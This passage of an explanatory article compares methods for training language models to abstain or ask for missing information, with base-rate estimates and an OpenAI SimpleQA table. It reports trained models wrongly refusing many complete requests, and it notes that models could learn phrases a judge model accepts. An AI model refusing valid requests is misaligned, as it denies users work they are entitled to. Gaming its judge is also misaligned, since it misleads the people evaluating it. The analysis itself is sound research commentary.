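Incomplete problems make up a far larger share of the test sets than of the requests most users are likely to send. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests lack a premise and the models behave as they did in Gu and colleagues' tests. The DeepSeek model trained with Judge-Then-Solve would correctly abstain on 44 of the 50 but would also refuse 72 of the 950 complete requests, so most of its refusals would be mistakes. Without that training, but with the check-first prompt, it would correctly abstain on 26 and wrongly refuse about 4. The Qwen model would correctly abstain on 36 and wrongly refuse 50 after training, compared with 33 and 11 when given only the prompt.

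Whether the extra refusals are worthwhile depends on the harm a made-up premise could do. Gu and colleagues argue that in medicine an unsupported answer can be worse than a needless refusal, which is plausible for a dog's dose of prednisone. For everyday arithmetic, the prompt seems the better choice. A needless question is also less of a problem than a needless refusal, because the user can answer it and carry on.

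### From deleted numbers to real requests

Researchers or models made most of the training problems by deleting part of a complete exercise or making it vague. Real requests more often leave out what the user takes for granted, and they may lack several things at once. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may not capture the messier ambiguity of real users' questions. A model could learn to spot the traces of editing, such as a word problem with one number too few, and still miss a gap that looks natural.

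Some evidence suggests that the training transfers to other kinds of problems. Gu and colleagues trained mainly on mathematics and also tested on history, science and medical diagnosis, though their overall results combine these subjects with mathematics. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that SURE raised abstention on subjective questions and questions with false premises from 46 to 61 percent. But they trained and tested their models with a warning that information might be missing, which ordinary users don't supply.

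In all three methods, language models judge the replies, both during training and in the final tests. A model can therefore learn which phrases the judge accepts. Tsvilodub and colleagues gave the judge they used to detect abstention a label indicating whether the model should abstain, although their instructions said the label could be wrong. Human checks generally found high agreement with the judges, but they covered small samples.

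Another limitation of ACA-RL is that it rewards the model for asking how old Quinn is but never gives it an answer. A useful assistant would also have to use the user's answer, notice if information was still missing, and solve the problem. Tong and colleagues leave that to future work.

All these training experiments used open models with between 1.5 and 30 billion parameters. For commercial models, developers' published results show behaviour without revealing the training behind it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions:

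| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini is 2 percentage points more accurate than the newer model. But if one point were deducted for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4. So a reasoning model can abstain on half the questions in a test with almost no loss of accuracy. However, SimpleQA measures guessing about facts, and the full-size GPT-5 still gave definite answers to most of the problems in the Missing-Premise Benchmark.
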